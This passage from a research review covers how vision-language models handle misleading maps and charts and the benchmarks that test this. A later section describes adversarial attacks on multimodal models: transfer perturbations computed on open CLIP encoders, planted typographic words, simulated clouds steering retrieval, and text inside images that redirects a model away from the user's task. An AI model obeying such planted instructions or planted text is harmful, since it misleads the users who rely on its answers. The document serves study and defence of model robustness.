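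Of all the changes, reversing the colours lowered both models' scores the most, and it lowered Claude's more than Qwen2-VL's. Across all the changes, Claude's scores fell most on questions that depend on the order of the classes, such as which of two states has the higher value. Averaged over all the changes and types of question, scores fell by only 0.65% for Claude and 1.68% for Qwen2-VL. But these averages are of little use for judging how models read misleading maps, because they mix one seriously misleading change with many harmless ones. Srivastava and colleagues list deceptive maps among the things they did not test.

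Some changes to the maps improved results. Claude did much better with a spectral palette, which runs through distinct hues like a rainbow. Cartographers distrust these palettes because they obscure the order of values, but red and green may be easier for a model to distinguish than two blues when it matches a state's colour to a legend.

Claude's score on choropleths also rose by about 7% when the team removed the legend. The prompt for those maps stated the colour rule in words, for instance that darker shades meant higher values, which gave the models a new hint and makes the rise less surprising. The team also had to drop two of the six question types, because nobody could answer them without a legend. One of these, finding the range of values in part of the country, was Claude's weakest in the main test, so dropping it would raise Claude's average unless the team also removed it from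 the baseline. Only 12 questions on each of 12 maps remained. On the maps with circles, Qwen2-VL's score fell by about 9% without a legend.

*ChoroplethMap-Bench* is a larger and newer test. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines*, generated its 2,400 maps from small groups of counties and replaced the county names with two-letter codes so that models could not rely on familiar places. Average accuracy varied by less than 2.5 points across 12 hues. The type of map mattered more, and 21 of 22 models did better when the map sorted its values into four classes than when its shades varied continuously. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 67.4% on the four-class maps and 55.3% on the continuous ones.

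In both comparisons, however, the models received the underlying numbers along with the map, so they could have answered many questions without using the colours. Sun and Wei worked together on both projects. In the second, Sun and colleagues showed 21 models the maps without the numbers, in 18 standard palettes. Average accuracy ranged from 51.2% for purples to 55.5% for a yellow-green scheme, and no palette differed significantly from plain blue once the team allowed for repeated questions about the same maps. Hue seems to matter little as long as darker shades represent higher values.

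Wei and colleagues also tested one model, InternVL3.5-8B, on maps with different class breaks. When it saw only the map, its accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% whichever method set the breaks. The team recalculated the correct answers for each new map, so the experiment measured whether the model could read the classes as drawn, not whether misleading breaks would lead it to a false conclusion about the data. If answers follow the classes, the regions with rates of 2 and 8 in the example above count as equal on the equal-interval map, and a model that says so is right.

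The map's appearance can't be the main reason accuracy fell with natural breaks. The drop was about 9 points when the model had both the map and the numbers, but nearly 13 points when it had the numbers alone.

### Shuffled and reversed colours

The strongest evidence that map design can mislead models comes from tests that changed the order of the colours. Sun and colleagues drew 1,152 maps with shades running from light to dark, then drew counterparts with the same shades assigned to the classes at random. Each map kept its legend, so a patient reader could still find every answer. They also gave a sample of the questions about the maps to six students of geographic information science.

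Shuffling the colours lowered the models' average accuracy from 53.7% to 44.5%. The students' accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.7%. The effect depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Models, ordered colours | Models, shuffled | People, ordered colours | People, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction or shared border | 59.3% | 59.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Class of one region | 64.1% | 60.2% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
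| Which of two regions is higher | 49.2% | 36.7% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Highest or lowest region | 58.4% | 33.8% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Clusters, trends and rings | 37.3% | 33.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Shuffling the colours did not affect performance on questions about direction and borders, which don't involve colour. It made matching one region to the legend only slightly harder. Performance fell much more when models had to rank regions against each other, even though they could have looked up each region's class in the legend. The models seem to have judged by how dark each region was instead.

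A smaller experiment with reversed colours supports this explanation. The team gave three open models maps on which lighter shades meant higher values, again with a correct legend. The models had to say whether one region's value was higher than, lower than or equal to another's, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. With shuffled colours, they scored between 33% and 38%, close to guessing. With reversed colours, all three did worse than guessing, with Qwen3.5-9B scoring 16.7%, InternVL3.5-8B 17.9% and GLM-4.6V-Flash 25.7%.

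When the colours were reversed, the models still followed the usual rule that darker means more, which led them to the wrong answer. Confusion alone would not have put their scores so far below chance. Reversed colours are therefore misleading, while shuffled colours are closer to a degraded image because they mostly remove a useful signal.

The three models are small, with about eight or nine billion parameters. The team ran them with compressed weights and limited answers to 64 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a legend step by step. Larger models might resist reversed colours better, but the results on shuffled maps give no strong reason to expect it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the two best models at reading well-made maps, had the largest drop, from 77.9% to 58.9%. Two small Gemma models lost almost nothing because they were barely reading even the well-made maps.

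Low contrast had a smaller effect. Halving the lightness differences between shades lowered the models' average accuracy by 2.0 points and the students' by 0.8.

### Map pairs designed to mislead

VisDeception, a benchmark by Mahbub and colleagues, includes 100 pairs of choropleth maps. In each pair, one map has a suitable palette and the other has a misleading one. Of the misleading maps, 38 use shades that are too similar, 37 use colours in no sensible order, and 25 use a rainbow. None simply reverses the scale. The Deception Score is the average increase in a model's error when the misleading image replaces the faithful one. For these maps, it is measured in steps on a seven-option scale.

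| Model | Deception Score on choropleths |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.16 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 |
| Gemma3-12B | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.15 |

These effects are modest. Bad map colours raised GPT-4o's error by less than half a step, while inverted axes on line charts raised it by almost two. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the map colours produced a higher score than any of the other seven kinds of misleader. That result may be due to chance, because the shift in answers was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

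The single score for all three palettes does not separate two kinds of failure. A model may fail because two shades are nearly identical, which makes the map unreadable, or because the order of the hues on a rainbow map misleads it even though the colours are easy to tell apart. A method that made models write out the chart's structure before answering lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.41 to −0.07 and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 0.16 to −0.02. This suggests that much of the information the models had missed was still in the images.

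Chen and colleagues tested a broader range of misleading maps but did not include faithful versions for comparison. Each of their questions has one wrong option suggested by the misleader and other wrong options unrelated to it. Across 16 models and ten chart types, choropleths had the highest share of answers that matched the misleader's option and the second-highest share of other wrong answers. Some of the answers that matched the misleader's option may therefore reflect poor map reading rather than deception.

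The same benchmark comes closest to testing raw counts. On charts that showed totals where the question called for rates, models chose the right answer in 28.7% of cases and the misleading one in 44.3%. Random guessing would give about 25% for each. These figures cover every chart type the benchmark used for this misleader, so they don't isolate maps.

### How weak map reading hides deception

Models read well-made maps much less reliably than people do. *FRIEDA* (2025) tests models on multi-step questions about real maps, which may require interpreting a legend, measuring a distance or combining several maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, among the best models of 2025, answered about 38% and 37% correctly, against about 85% for people. Of the classified errors, 24% came from failing to line up scales or shared features across maps and 16% from confusing spatial relations, such as placing one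 region inside another that it only touched. Models also make mistakes on simpler tasks. *CartoMapQA* (2025) reports that they tend to count too few features on a map, and *MapVerse* (2026) reports that they take information from the wrong map when a page has several.

Newer models do better on the simpler maps in the choropleth tests. Given only the map, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.3% on *ChoroplethMap-Bench*, while four geography undergraduates averaged 92.9% on a quarter of the maps. Most models scored far lower, including GPT-5.5 at 44.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 47.1%. Guessing would score 27.6%. When Wei and colleagues also supplied the numbers and region outlines as text, GPT-5.5 rose to 76.0%, so much of its difficulty was in extracting information from the image.

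The way researchers prompt a model also affects these scores. Telling Kimi K2.5 to reason step by step lowered its map-only accuracy from 63.1% to 56.9%. Having it draft three answers and choose among them raised accuracy to 68.2% but used about five times as many tokens. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from how the models were prompted.

Poor reading limits how much deception a test can detect. Suppose a question has $k$ options, and a model reads the map correctly in a share $p$ of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy on faithful maps is

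$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

If a misleader turned every correct reading into a wrong answer, only the lucky guesses would remain, so accuracy could fall by at most

$$p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

With three answer options, a model that scores 90% on faithful maps can lose up to 85 points, while one that scores 50% can lose no more than 25, however easy it is to fool.

Shuffling the colours lowered the models' and students' scores by similar amounts, but the models lost a much larger share of their margin above chance. On questions about which of two regions is higher, the models began 16 points above chance and lost 12.5, about four-fifths of that margin. The students began 63 points above chance and lost 10, about a sixth of theirs.

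Sun and colleagues showed the same problem directly in a further experiment, in which they halved the resolution of the maps in each direction. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy with ordered colours fell from 59.1% to 35.8%, and the drop in accuracy from shuffling the colours shrank from 12.8 points to 4.2. That smaller drop alone would make the model look three times as robust, even though it could hardly read the maps.

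Models that read maps better can also lose more accuracy when the colours are shuffled, because they have more correct answers to lose. The team trained three models on similar maps, some with ordered colours and some with shuffled ones, and all three became much more accurate. Shuffling then lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 21.5 points, up from 12.8 before training. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the drop stayed about the same, at 11.8 points after training and 12.4 before. Training on shuffled maps did not remove the weakness.

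### The map devices that lack a test

Colour is the only map device that researchers have tested on models with faithful and misleading versions of the same data. No such test exists for projection, although the Mercator map is probably the best-known misleading map. Chen and colleagues mention it in their introduction, but none of their 21 misleaders is a projection. Srivastava and colleagues drew all their maps in one projection that suits the United States. A test could show the same countries in Mercator and in an equal-area projection and ask the model which of two countries is larger. The maps would have to omit place names, because a model may answer from memory that, for example, Africa is larger than Greenland.

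No test covers large empty regions either. The cartograms in *MapIQ* give every state the same area, but the questions are about the values of states or groups of states, never about the share of the population living in the dark-shaded states. Raw counts still need a test that pairs a map of counts with a map of rates and includes a question about risk that can be answered only from the map of rates.

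Class breaks would be the easiest to add, since the mapmaker only has to move a boundary. In the example with eight regions, the question could be whether at least half of them have a rate above 20. The equal-interval map shows that they don't. On the equal-count map, four regions are dark and the legend gives their range as 6 to 40, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined from the map.

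## Altered pixels, planted words and forged satellite images

The design of a misleading chart or map can fool people as well as models. An attacker can also deceive a model by changing an image's pixels, placing a word in the scene or forging the whole picture. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on photographs and satellite images, so the results apply to charts only indirectly.

### How a small change to the pixels misleads a model

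An adversarial perturbation is the solution to an optimisation problem. The attacker sets a limit on how much the image may change, then looks for the change within that limit that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of colour values, $\delta$ is the change, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the right answer. The function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Under the constraint, no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16 lets each one move by about 6% of the range.

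Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that multimodal models are harder to attack because they write free text, so the attacker has no fixed label to aim for. The paper distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the answer the attacker chose.

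A simplified model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier's score for the right label is a weighted sum of $n$ colour values, with all weights of the same size $w$. If an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by $n\varepsilon w$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by only about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. The attacker's change therefore has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a random one. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, that is about 388 times. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, so this number is only an illustration.

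Solving the problem directly requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies keep private. Attackers instead compute the change on an open model and submit the altered image to the closed one. This often works because multimodal models tend to use similar visual encoders. Many use CLIP, which was trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, or an encoder trained in a similar way. A targeted attack alters an image so that its vector resembles that of a target picture. If several open encoders all give the two images similar vectors, an encoder the attacker has never used may do so too.

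In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each described an altered photo of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants.

### GeoThreat and the attack success rate

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied a targeted attack to aerial and satellite images. The team made 500 pairs of images from two collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU. The two images in each pair showed different types of land cover. The team altered each image once, using the other image in its pair as the target. They computed the changes using five versions of CLIP, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and asked other models to describe each altered image in one sentence.

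A language model then scored how similar this sentence was to the same model's description of the target image. An attempt counted as a success if the score was above 0.5, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | UCM images altered | SIRI-WHU images altered |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2% | 80.8% |
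| GeoChat | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% |

With unaltered images, the rate was 0% for every model, so coincidence doesn't explain why descriptions of the altered images matched the targets. In one example, models described an altered image of a residential area as a parking lot with cars. GeoChat and TeoChat specialize in aerial and satellite images, but this gave them little protection.

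These rates depend on the attack as well as the model. On the UCM images, an older method called AdvDiffVLM succeeded against GPT-5-mini 2.0% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the best of the other methods. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

Success rates also depend on the threshold for success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.9 on ordinary photographs. Its attack succeeded 12.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8% against GPT-5.4. The average similarity for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61. GPT-5-mini had the same average on Fu and colleagues' altered SIRI-WHU images, but the success rate there was 70.6%. The two studies used different images and attacks, but much of the gap between 12.1% and 70.6% probably comes from the threshold.

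Neither extended reasoning nor a newer model clearly made the attacks less successful. When the models reasoned before answering, the success rate at the 0.9 threshold was 15.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% against GPT-5.4, close to the rates without reasoning. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against the newer Claude 4.7.

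### Simulated clouds that mislead a search

Some systems look up texts before they answer a question about an image. A retriever turns the image and each text in a collection into vectors, then passes the texts closest to the image to the model. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked this search by laying simulated cloud and haze over 700 aerial and satellite images and adjusting its shape and density until the retriever favoured texts about weather.

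They also tested ordinary damage, which makes this one of the clearest comparisons between deliberate and accidental changes. The results below are for GeoRSCLIP, a retriever trained on aerial and satellite images.

| Change to the image | Top five texts changed | Weather text in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Blur | 99.7% | 0.9% |
| Brightness haze | 76.7% | 1.1% |
| Random clouds | 93.3% | 5.6% |
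| Simulated clouds, fixed settings | 98.0% | 16.4% |
| Simulated clouds, chosen settings | 99.7% | 43.3% |

Blur disrupted the search as often as the chosen clouds did, but it almost never led to texts about weather. The chosen clouds steered the retriever toward those texts. They worked less well on the other four retrievers, where 8.6% to 39.3% of searches returned a weather text.

Cloud density accounts for part of the effect. On the larger of two CLIP retrievers from OpenAI, the densest clouds with fixed settings returned weather texts in 26.0% of searches, compared with 39.3% for clouds with chosen settings. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the clouds can be visible, and making them fainter reduced the share to 8.0% on GeoRSCLIP. Compressing, shrinking or slightly blurring the altered images left the share between 37% and 43%, so the attack does not rely on fragile pixel patterns.

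The team then tested whether the misleading texts affected answers, using only the 303 images on which the first stage of the attack had worked, meaning that a weather text had reached the top five. Qwen2.5-VL, the most affected of six models, gave new weather-related answers for 172 of these images (57%), and LLaVA-1.5 did so for 86 (28%). These percentages apply only to the selected images. Qwen2.5-VL's 172 answers are about 25% of the full set of 700.

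It is also unclear how many of these answers were mistakes. If someone adds haze to a picture, a model that mentions haze has described the picture correctly. The altered image is false, like the chart that swapped Mars and Jupiter, so the model's answer is wrong only about the real place.

### Random damage to charts

Moured and colleagues did not tailor the damage in CHAOS, the chart benchmark described earlier, to any model. For each type of damage, they set the mildest level at the strongest one where at least 90% of the people they tested could still answer a question about the chart.

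At that level, five general-purpose models lost between 2 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. Models trained specifically on charts often lost much more. ChartAssistant fell from 79.9% to 48.3%, and two of the other four chart models lost nearly 30 points each. High accuracy on clean charts is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a poor scan.

A model that resists random damage can still be vulnerable to an attack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 2.3 points on the mildly damaged charts, the smallest drop of any model, but GeoThreat redirected about 80% of the model's descriptions of satellite images. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison. A direct test would apply random changes and attacker-chosen changes of equal size to the same charts.

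CHAOS combines the results into a robustness score:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left[1 - \frac{1-A_k}{(A_k/A_0)^2 + 1/A_0}\right]$$

Here $A_0$ is accuracy on clean charts and $A_k$ is accuracy at severity level $k$. Moured and colleagues intended the score to be 1 if damage has no effect and 0 if accuracy falls to zero, but the formula gives these values only when accuracy on clean charts is perfect. A model that scores 60% on both clean and damaged charts gets 0.85. If accuracy falls to zero at every level, the score is $1 - A_0$, so a model that started at 90% gets 0.10 and one that started at 50% gets 0.50. The accuracy figures for each level are a better guide to the effect of damage.

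### Words that override the object

A typographic attack places a misleading word in the picture. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cat picture with the word "Goose" on it, which CLIP usually misclassifies. They count an attack as successful when the model is much more likely to name the word than the object. Unlike a perturbation, the word is plainly visible, and an attacker can add it with just a pen.

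*Not What You Asked For* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with showing in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP name the label instead of the object. They described this as "reading first, looking later". Liu and colleagues found that certain attention heads, the parts of the encoder that pass information between image patches, respond mainly to text. Reducing the influence of those heads made classification more accurate under attack, which is good evidence that the heads help cause the problem.

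In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,162 photographs to measure the effect. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, they copied each photograph and covered the writing with the colour of the note. The object, lighting and background stayed the same, so any difference in a model's answers comes from the word.

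Researchers first tested 99 CLIP-type models, which choose the label that best matches an image. Notes with handwritten words lowered the models' average accuracy by 26 percentage points. The researchers then asked eleven multimodal models to choose between the object and the word on the note.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
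| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models use the same visual encoder, which chose the right label for only 33.9% of the photographs when tested alone. The largest LLaVA, with 34 billion parameters, still reached 84.9%, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify the object in most cases, and a stronger language model can make better use of it. Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0% despite having 90 billion parameters. In a preliminary experiment, giving LLaVA a more resistant encoder brought no clear gain.

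An eight-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 39.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It therefore followed the written word more often than chance would predict, much as small models followed darkness on maps with reversed colours. The question may have made the attack easier by offering the written word as an answer. Westerhoff and colleagues note that more varied prompts would give a more reliable measure.

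Text in an image can give a model instructions as well as name the wrong object. *QuISE* (2026) reports that later experiments used such instructions to get models to abandon the user's task for another. Ignoring all text is not a workable defense on charts, because a model needs the title, labels and axis numbers. It has to judge whether the words fit the rest of the picture. SCAM doesn't test this, since the word on its sticky notes is always irrelevant.

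### Forged satellite images and detectors

A forged satellite image shows buildings, roads or terrain that were not there, or hides ones that were. A model can read such an image perfectly and still describe the place wrongly. The usual safeguard is a separate detector trained to classify images as real or fake, so the detector's results don't measure how well multimodal models answer questions.

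Some forgeries come entirely from an image generator. Others are real images in which the forger has altered an area, by pasting in something from another image, duplicating part of the same image, or having a generator fill in a chosen region.

Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, trained detectors on about 138,000 real and generated images from two collections, DM-AER and FSI. The best detector was a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. It classified 95.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02% for a convolutional network, which starts by analysing small neighbouring areas. Yerzhanuly concluded that the transformer performs better on unfamiliar images, but the test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the result doesn't show how either detector would perform on forgeries from a new generator.

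Such scores may not carry over to other images. In *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) found obvious flaws in existing collections, including blur, warped features and website logos. A detector can score well by learning these flaws.

To test this, members of the same group then built a larger collection of 18,410 images, with real ones from six sources and fully generated ones from eight generators (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026, *GDD*). They trained five detectors on part of the collection and tested them under three conditions. The table shows overall accuracy.

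| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

All five detectors lost accuracy on images from new generators, though UnivFD fell by only two points. DINOv3-sup caught 99% of fakes from familiar generators but only 72% from new ones. Real images from new sources caused false alarms. Co-SPY correctly classified 89% of real images from familiar sources but only 54% from new ones.

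Accuracy fell further when detectors were tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. AIDE, trained on DM-AER, scored 100% on that collection and 54% on GDD, where guessing would score 50%. When trained on FSI, it scored 100% on FSI and 48% on GDD. Yerzhanuly used the same collections with other detectors. Variety in the training images seems to matter more than their number. RSFAKE-1M has a million images and GDD has about 2% as many, but detectors trained on GDD averaged 71% on other collections, compared with 63% for those trained on RSFAKE-1M.

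Finding the altered area is a separate task, and its tests need a map of exactly which pixels someone changed. The first of the two Oak Ridge National Laboratory collections has these maps for 30 manipulated images, which its creators recommend for testing rather than training. GDD has 2,410 manipulated images. Its tests use the F1 score, which compares the pixels a program marks as altered with those that really are:

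$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of altered pixels the program marks, $FP$ the number of genuine pixels it marks, and $FN$ the number of altered pixels it misses. TruFor, a program trained on the older FLDCF collection, scored 0.951 on that collection but 0.266 on GDD. After training on GDD, it scored 0.795 there and 0.411 on FLDCF. Objects duplicated within one image were among the hardest alterations to locate. GDD has no separate test of whether these programs can locate edits made by unfamiliar generators.

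### What the different scores hold fixed

Accuracy under attack, attack success rate and detection rate measure different things, so 70% on one can't be compared with 70% on another. Suppose a model names the object correctly in 90 of 100 photographs. After an attack, it names 60 correctly and gives the attacker's chosen answer for 12 of the other 40. Accuracy under attack is 60%, a fall of 30 points, while the targeted attack success rate is 12%.

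Accuracy under attack counts every error equally, with the questions and right answers held fixed. As with misleading charts, it needs a matching score on clean images. A targeted attack success rate counts only a specified wrong answer as success, with the attack method, the limit on changes and the threshold also held fixed. An attack that turns a description into nonsense therefore lowers accuracy but fails as a targeted attack. In SCAM, the two measures give the same information because the planted word is the only wrong option.

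A detection rate is the share of forgeries a detector catches, for a given set of forgeries and a given cut-off for calling an image fake. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of real images wrongly flagged, since a detector that called every image fake would catch every forgery. Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when forgeries are rare. In its hardest test, DINOv3-sup caught 72% of fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of real images. If 100 of 10,000 images were forged, at those rates it would flag 72 forgeries and 693 real images, so about 9% of its warnings would be right.

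## Accuracy on misleading charts compared with clean ones

The simplest measure of how much misleading charts affect a model is the accuracy gap, its score on clean charts minus its score on misleading ones. Tonglet and colleagues measured this gap for their 19 models from 2023 and 2024. They took most of their questions from three tests written for people, so there are human scores to compare with the models'.

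### Three tests written for people

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) measures how well someone reads ordinary charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 charts, each of a different type. *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy* (Bendeck and Stasko, 2024) lists eight kinds of task in the test, including looking up a value, finding a trend and comparing items. Wrong answers lower the score more than skipped ones, which discourages guessing.

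*Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026) classifies VLAT as a test of comprehension and CALVI, the test with "trick" questions described earlier, as a test of critical thinking.

CHARTOM has 56 questions, each with two charts of the same data, one faithful and one misleading. Of the 56, 28 are multiple choice, 20 require a number and 8 require ranking items. The data in CHARTOM and CALVI are invented, so a model can't get the answers from its training.

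Tonglet and colleagues added 42 misleading charts from the real world and wrote a multiple-choice question for each.

| Source | Questions on misleading charts | Questions on clean charts |
|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 45 | 15 |
| CHARTOM | 56 | 56 |
| VLAT | 0 | 53 |
| Real-world charts | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 124 |

Only the CHARTOM questions appear in both columns. The rest of the clean set asks different questions about different data.

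### The first results

All 19 models did worse on the misleading charts. They averaged 26.4% accuracy on those and about 50% on the clean charts, a gap of 23.8 points. Random guessing would score 25.6% on the misleading set.

| Model | Misleading | Clean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.9% | 71.8% | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 64.5% | 28.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.3% | 66.9% | 32.6 |
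| InternVL2.5-38B | 31.5% | 63.7% | 32.2 |
| GPT-4 | 30.8% | 52.4% | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 25.2% | 42.7% | 17.5 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 21.7% | 55.7% | 34.0 |
| TinyChart-3B | 18.9% | 22.6% | 3.7 |

With so few questions, each score is uncertain by roughly eight points in either direction. That is too uncertain to rank models with similar scores, but it can't explain gaps of 30 points. TinyChart answered fewer than a quarter of the clean questions correctly, so its small gap is not a sign of robustness.

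An average so close to the guessing level might suggest that the models were guessing. On the multiple-choice questions alone, they averaged 30.6% on misleading charts, slightly below the 31.3% expected from guessing, and 60.6% on clean ones. But a model can score at the guessing level without guessing. Suppose it reads a chart properly in a share $r$ of cases, gives the answer the misleader suggests in a share $d$, and otherwise guesses among $k$ options. Its accuracy is

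$$a = r + \frac{1 - r - d}{k}.$$

This equals the guessing level, $1/k$, whenever $d = (k-1)\,r$. On questions with four options, a model that reads 15% of the charts correctly and is misled by 45% of them scores 25%, the same as a model that guesses without looking at the charts. To tell these models apart, a test has to record which wrong answers they choose.

### Harder questions or misleading charts

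The accuracy gap also has a second possible cause, because the questions about misleading charts may simply be harder. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy on the clean set and $M$ its accuracy on the misleading set. Let $F$ be the accuracy it would have on the misleading set's questions if someone redrew those charts faithfully. Then

$$C - M = (C - F) + (F - M).$$

The first difference on the right comes from the choice of questions, and only the second comes from the misleading designs. $F$ is unknown for most of the 143 questions because no faithful versions of their charts exist.

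CHARTOM does have faithful versions, so $C$ and $F$ are the same on its 56 questions, and the whole gap comes from the change of chart. The models averaged 47.9% on the faithful charts and 21.9% on the misleading ones, a gap of 26.0 points. On the remaining, unmatched questions, the gap is about 23 points. If harder questions were the main cause of the overall gap, it would be smaller on the matched questions, but it is about 3 points larger there than on the unmatched ones.

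The matched questions also differ greatly by type. All the number and ranking questions in the study come from CHARTOM, so subtracting them from the CHARTOM totals leaves its 28 multiple-choice questions.

| CHARTOM questions | Faithful charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (28) | 81% | 35% |
| Give a number (20) | 14% | 12% |
| Rank items (8) | 18% | 3% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the models scored 46 points lower with misleading charts than with faithful ones, nearly twice the average gap for the whole study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered all 28 questions correctly on the faithful charts and 15 on the misleading ones. GPT-4o fell from 26 to 8. The effect is hard to see on questions that ask for a number, because the models rarely gave a value within 5% of the right one even on a faithful chart.

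This is the study's best evidence that misleading designs lower accuracy, but it covers only seven misleaders and uses invented data. It also doesn't separate charts that mislead from charts that are just hard to read. For example, every misleading chart in the ranking questions has a 3D effect, which can make bar heights unclear without suggesting any particular wrong order.

Some questions could not be matched with a clean chart. For cherry-picked data, the right answer is often that the chart doesn't contain enough information, and adding the missing data would change that answer. The models averaged 10.5% on the six cherry-picking questions. Fourteen of the 19 models got none right, and GPT-4o got five right.

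### Where models and people differ

People also do much worse on the misleading charts. The human averages below come from the earlier studies in which people took these tests.

| Test | People, clean | People, misleading | Models, clean | Models, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

Accuracy drops by about 40 points for people and 27 for models on misleading charts, but the models had far fewer right answers on clean charts to begin with. On both tests the models lost about 54% of their clean-chart accuracy, while people lost 51% on CALVI and 45% on CHARTOM. By that measure, misleading charts affected the models of 2023 and 2024 about as much as they affect people, or slightly more.

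People and models sometimes had trouble with different designs. On charts that represent values by area, people averaged 91.5% and models 7.4%. With dual axes, people averaged 16.1% on CHARTOM, while models averaged 35.5% across all dual-axis questions. Both groups struggled with 3D effects. The models did best on charts with misleading annotations (50.5%) and on charts whose bars or slices don't match their printed values (44.4%). In the second case, a model can read the printed number and ignore the shape.

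These comparisons are rough because the study had only five questions on area and eight on dual axes, and because the figures are raw scores, not drops in accuracy compared with a faithful chart. A model may fail on bubble charts because the circles give a false impression, or because it can't estimate the area of any circle. Still, the difference on area is more than 80 points, so models probably don't read such charts the way people do. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that models will need some protections that differ from those designed for people.

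The models scored higher on the real-world charts, averaging 34.7%. Memory is probably part of the reason, since GPT-4o answered half of a selected group of these questions correctly without seeing the charts. Much of the leading commercial models' advantage over the others came from the real-world charts, so their overall scores on misleading charts probably overstate how well they read such charts.

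### Wrong answers that the misleader suggests

Recording which wrong option a model chooses can give more direct evidence that a chart deceived it. Chen and colleagues built *Misleading ChartQA*, a benchmark of 3,026 questions, for this purpose, and the published version of the study tests 24 models. Only one wrong option per question matches the misleader, so the benchmark can separate errors that the misleader would produce from those with other causes, such as misreading a label or miscalculating.

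Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, define a trap answer as the option that follows from a chart's visible trend when the data support a different answer. If an inverted axis makes a rising death toll look like a falling one, "deaths fell" is the trap answer.

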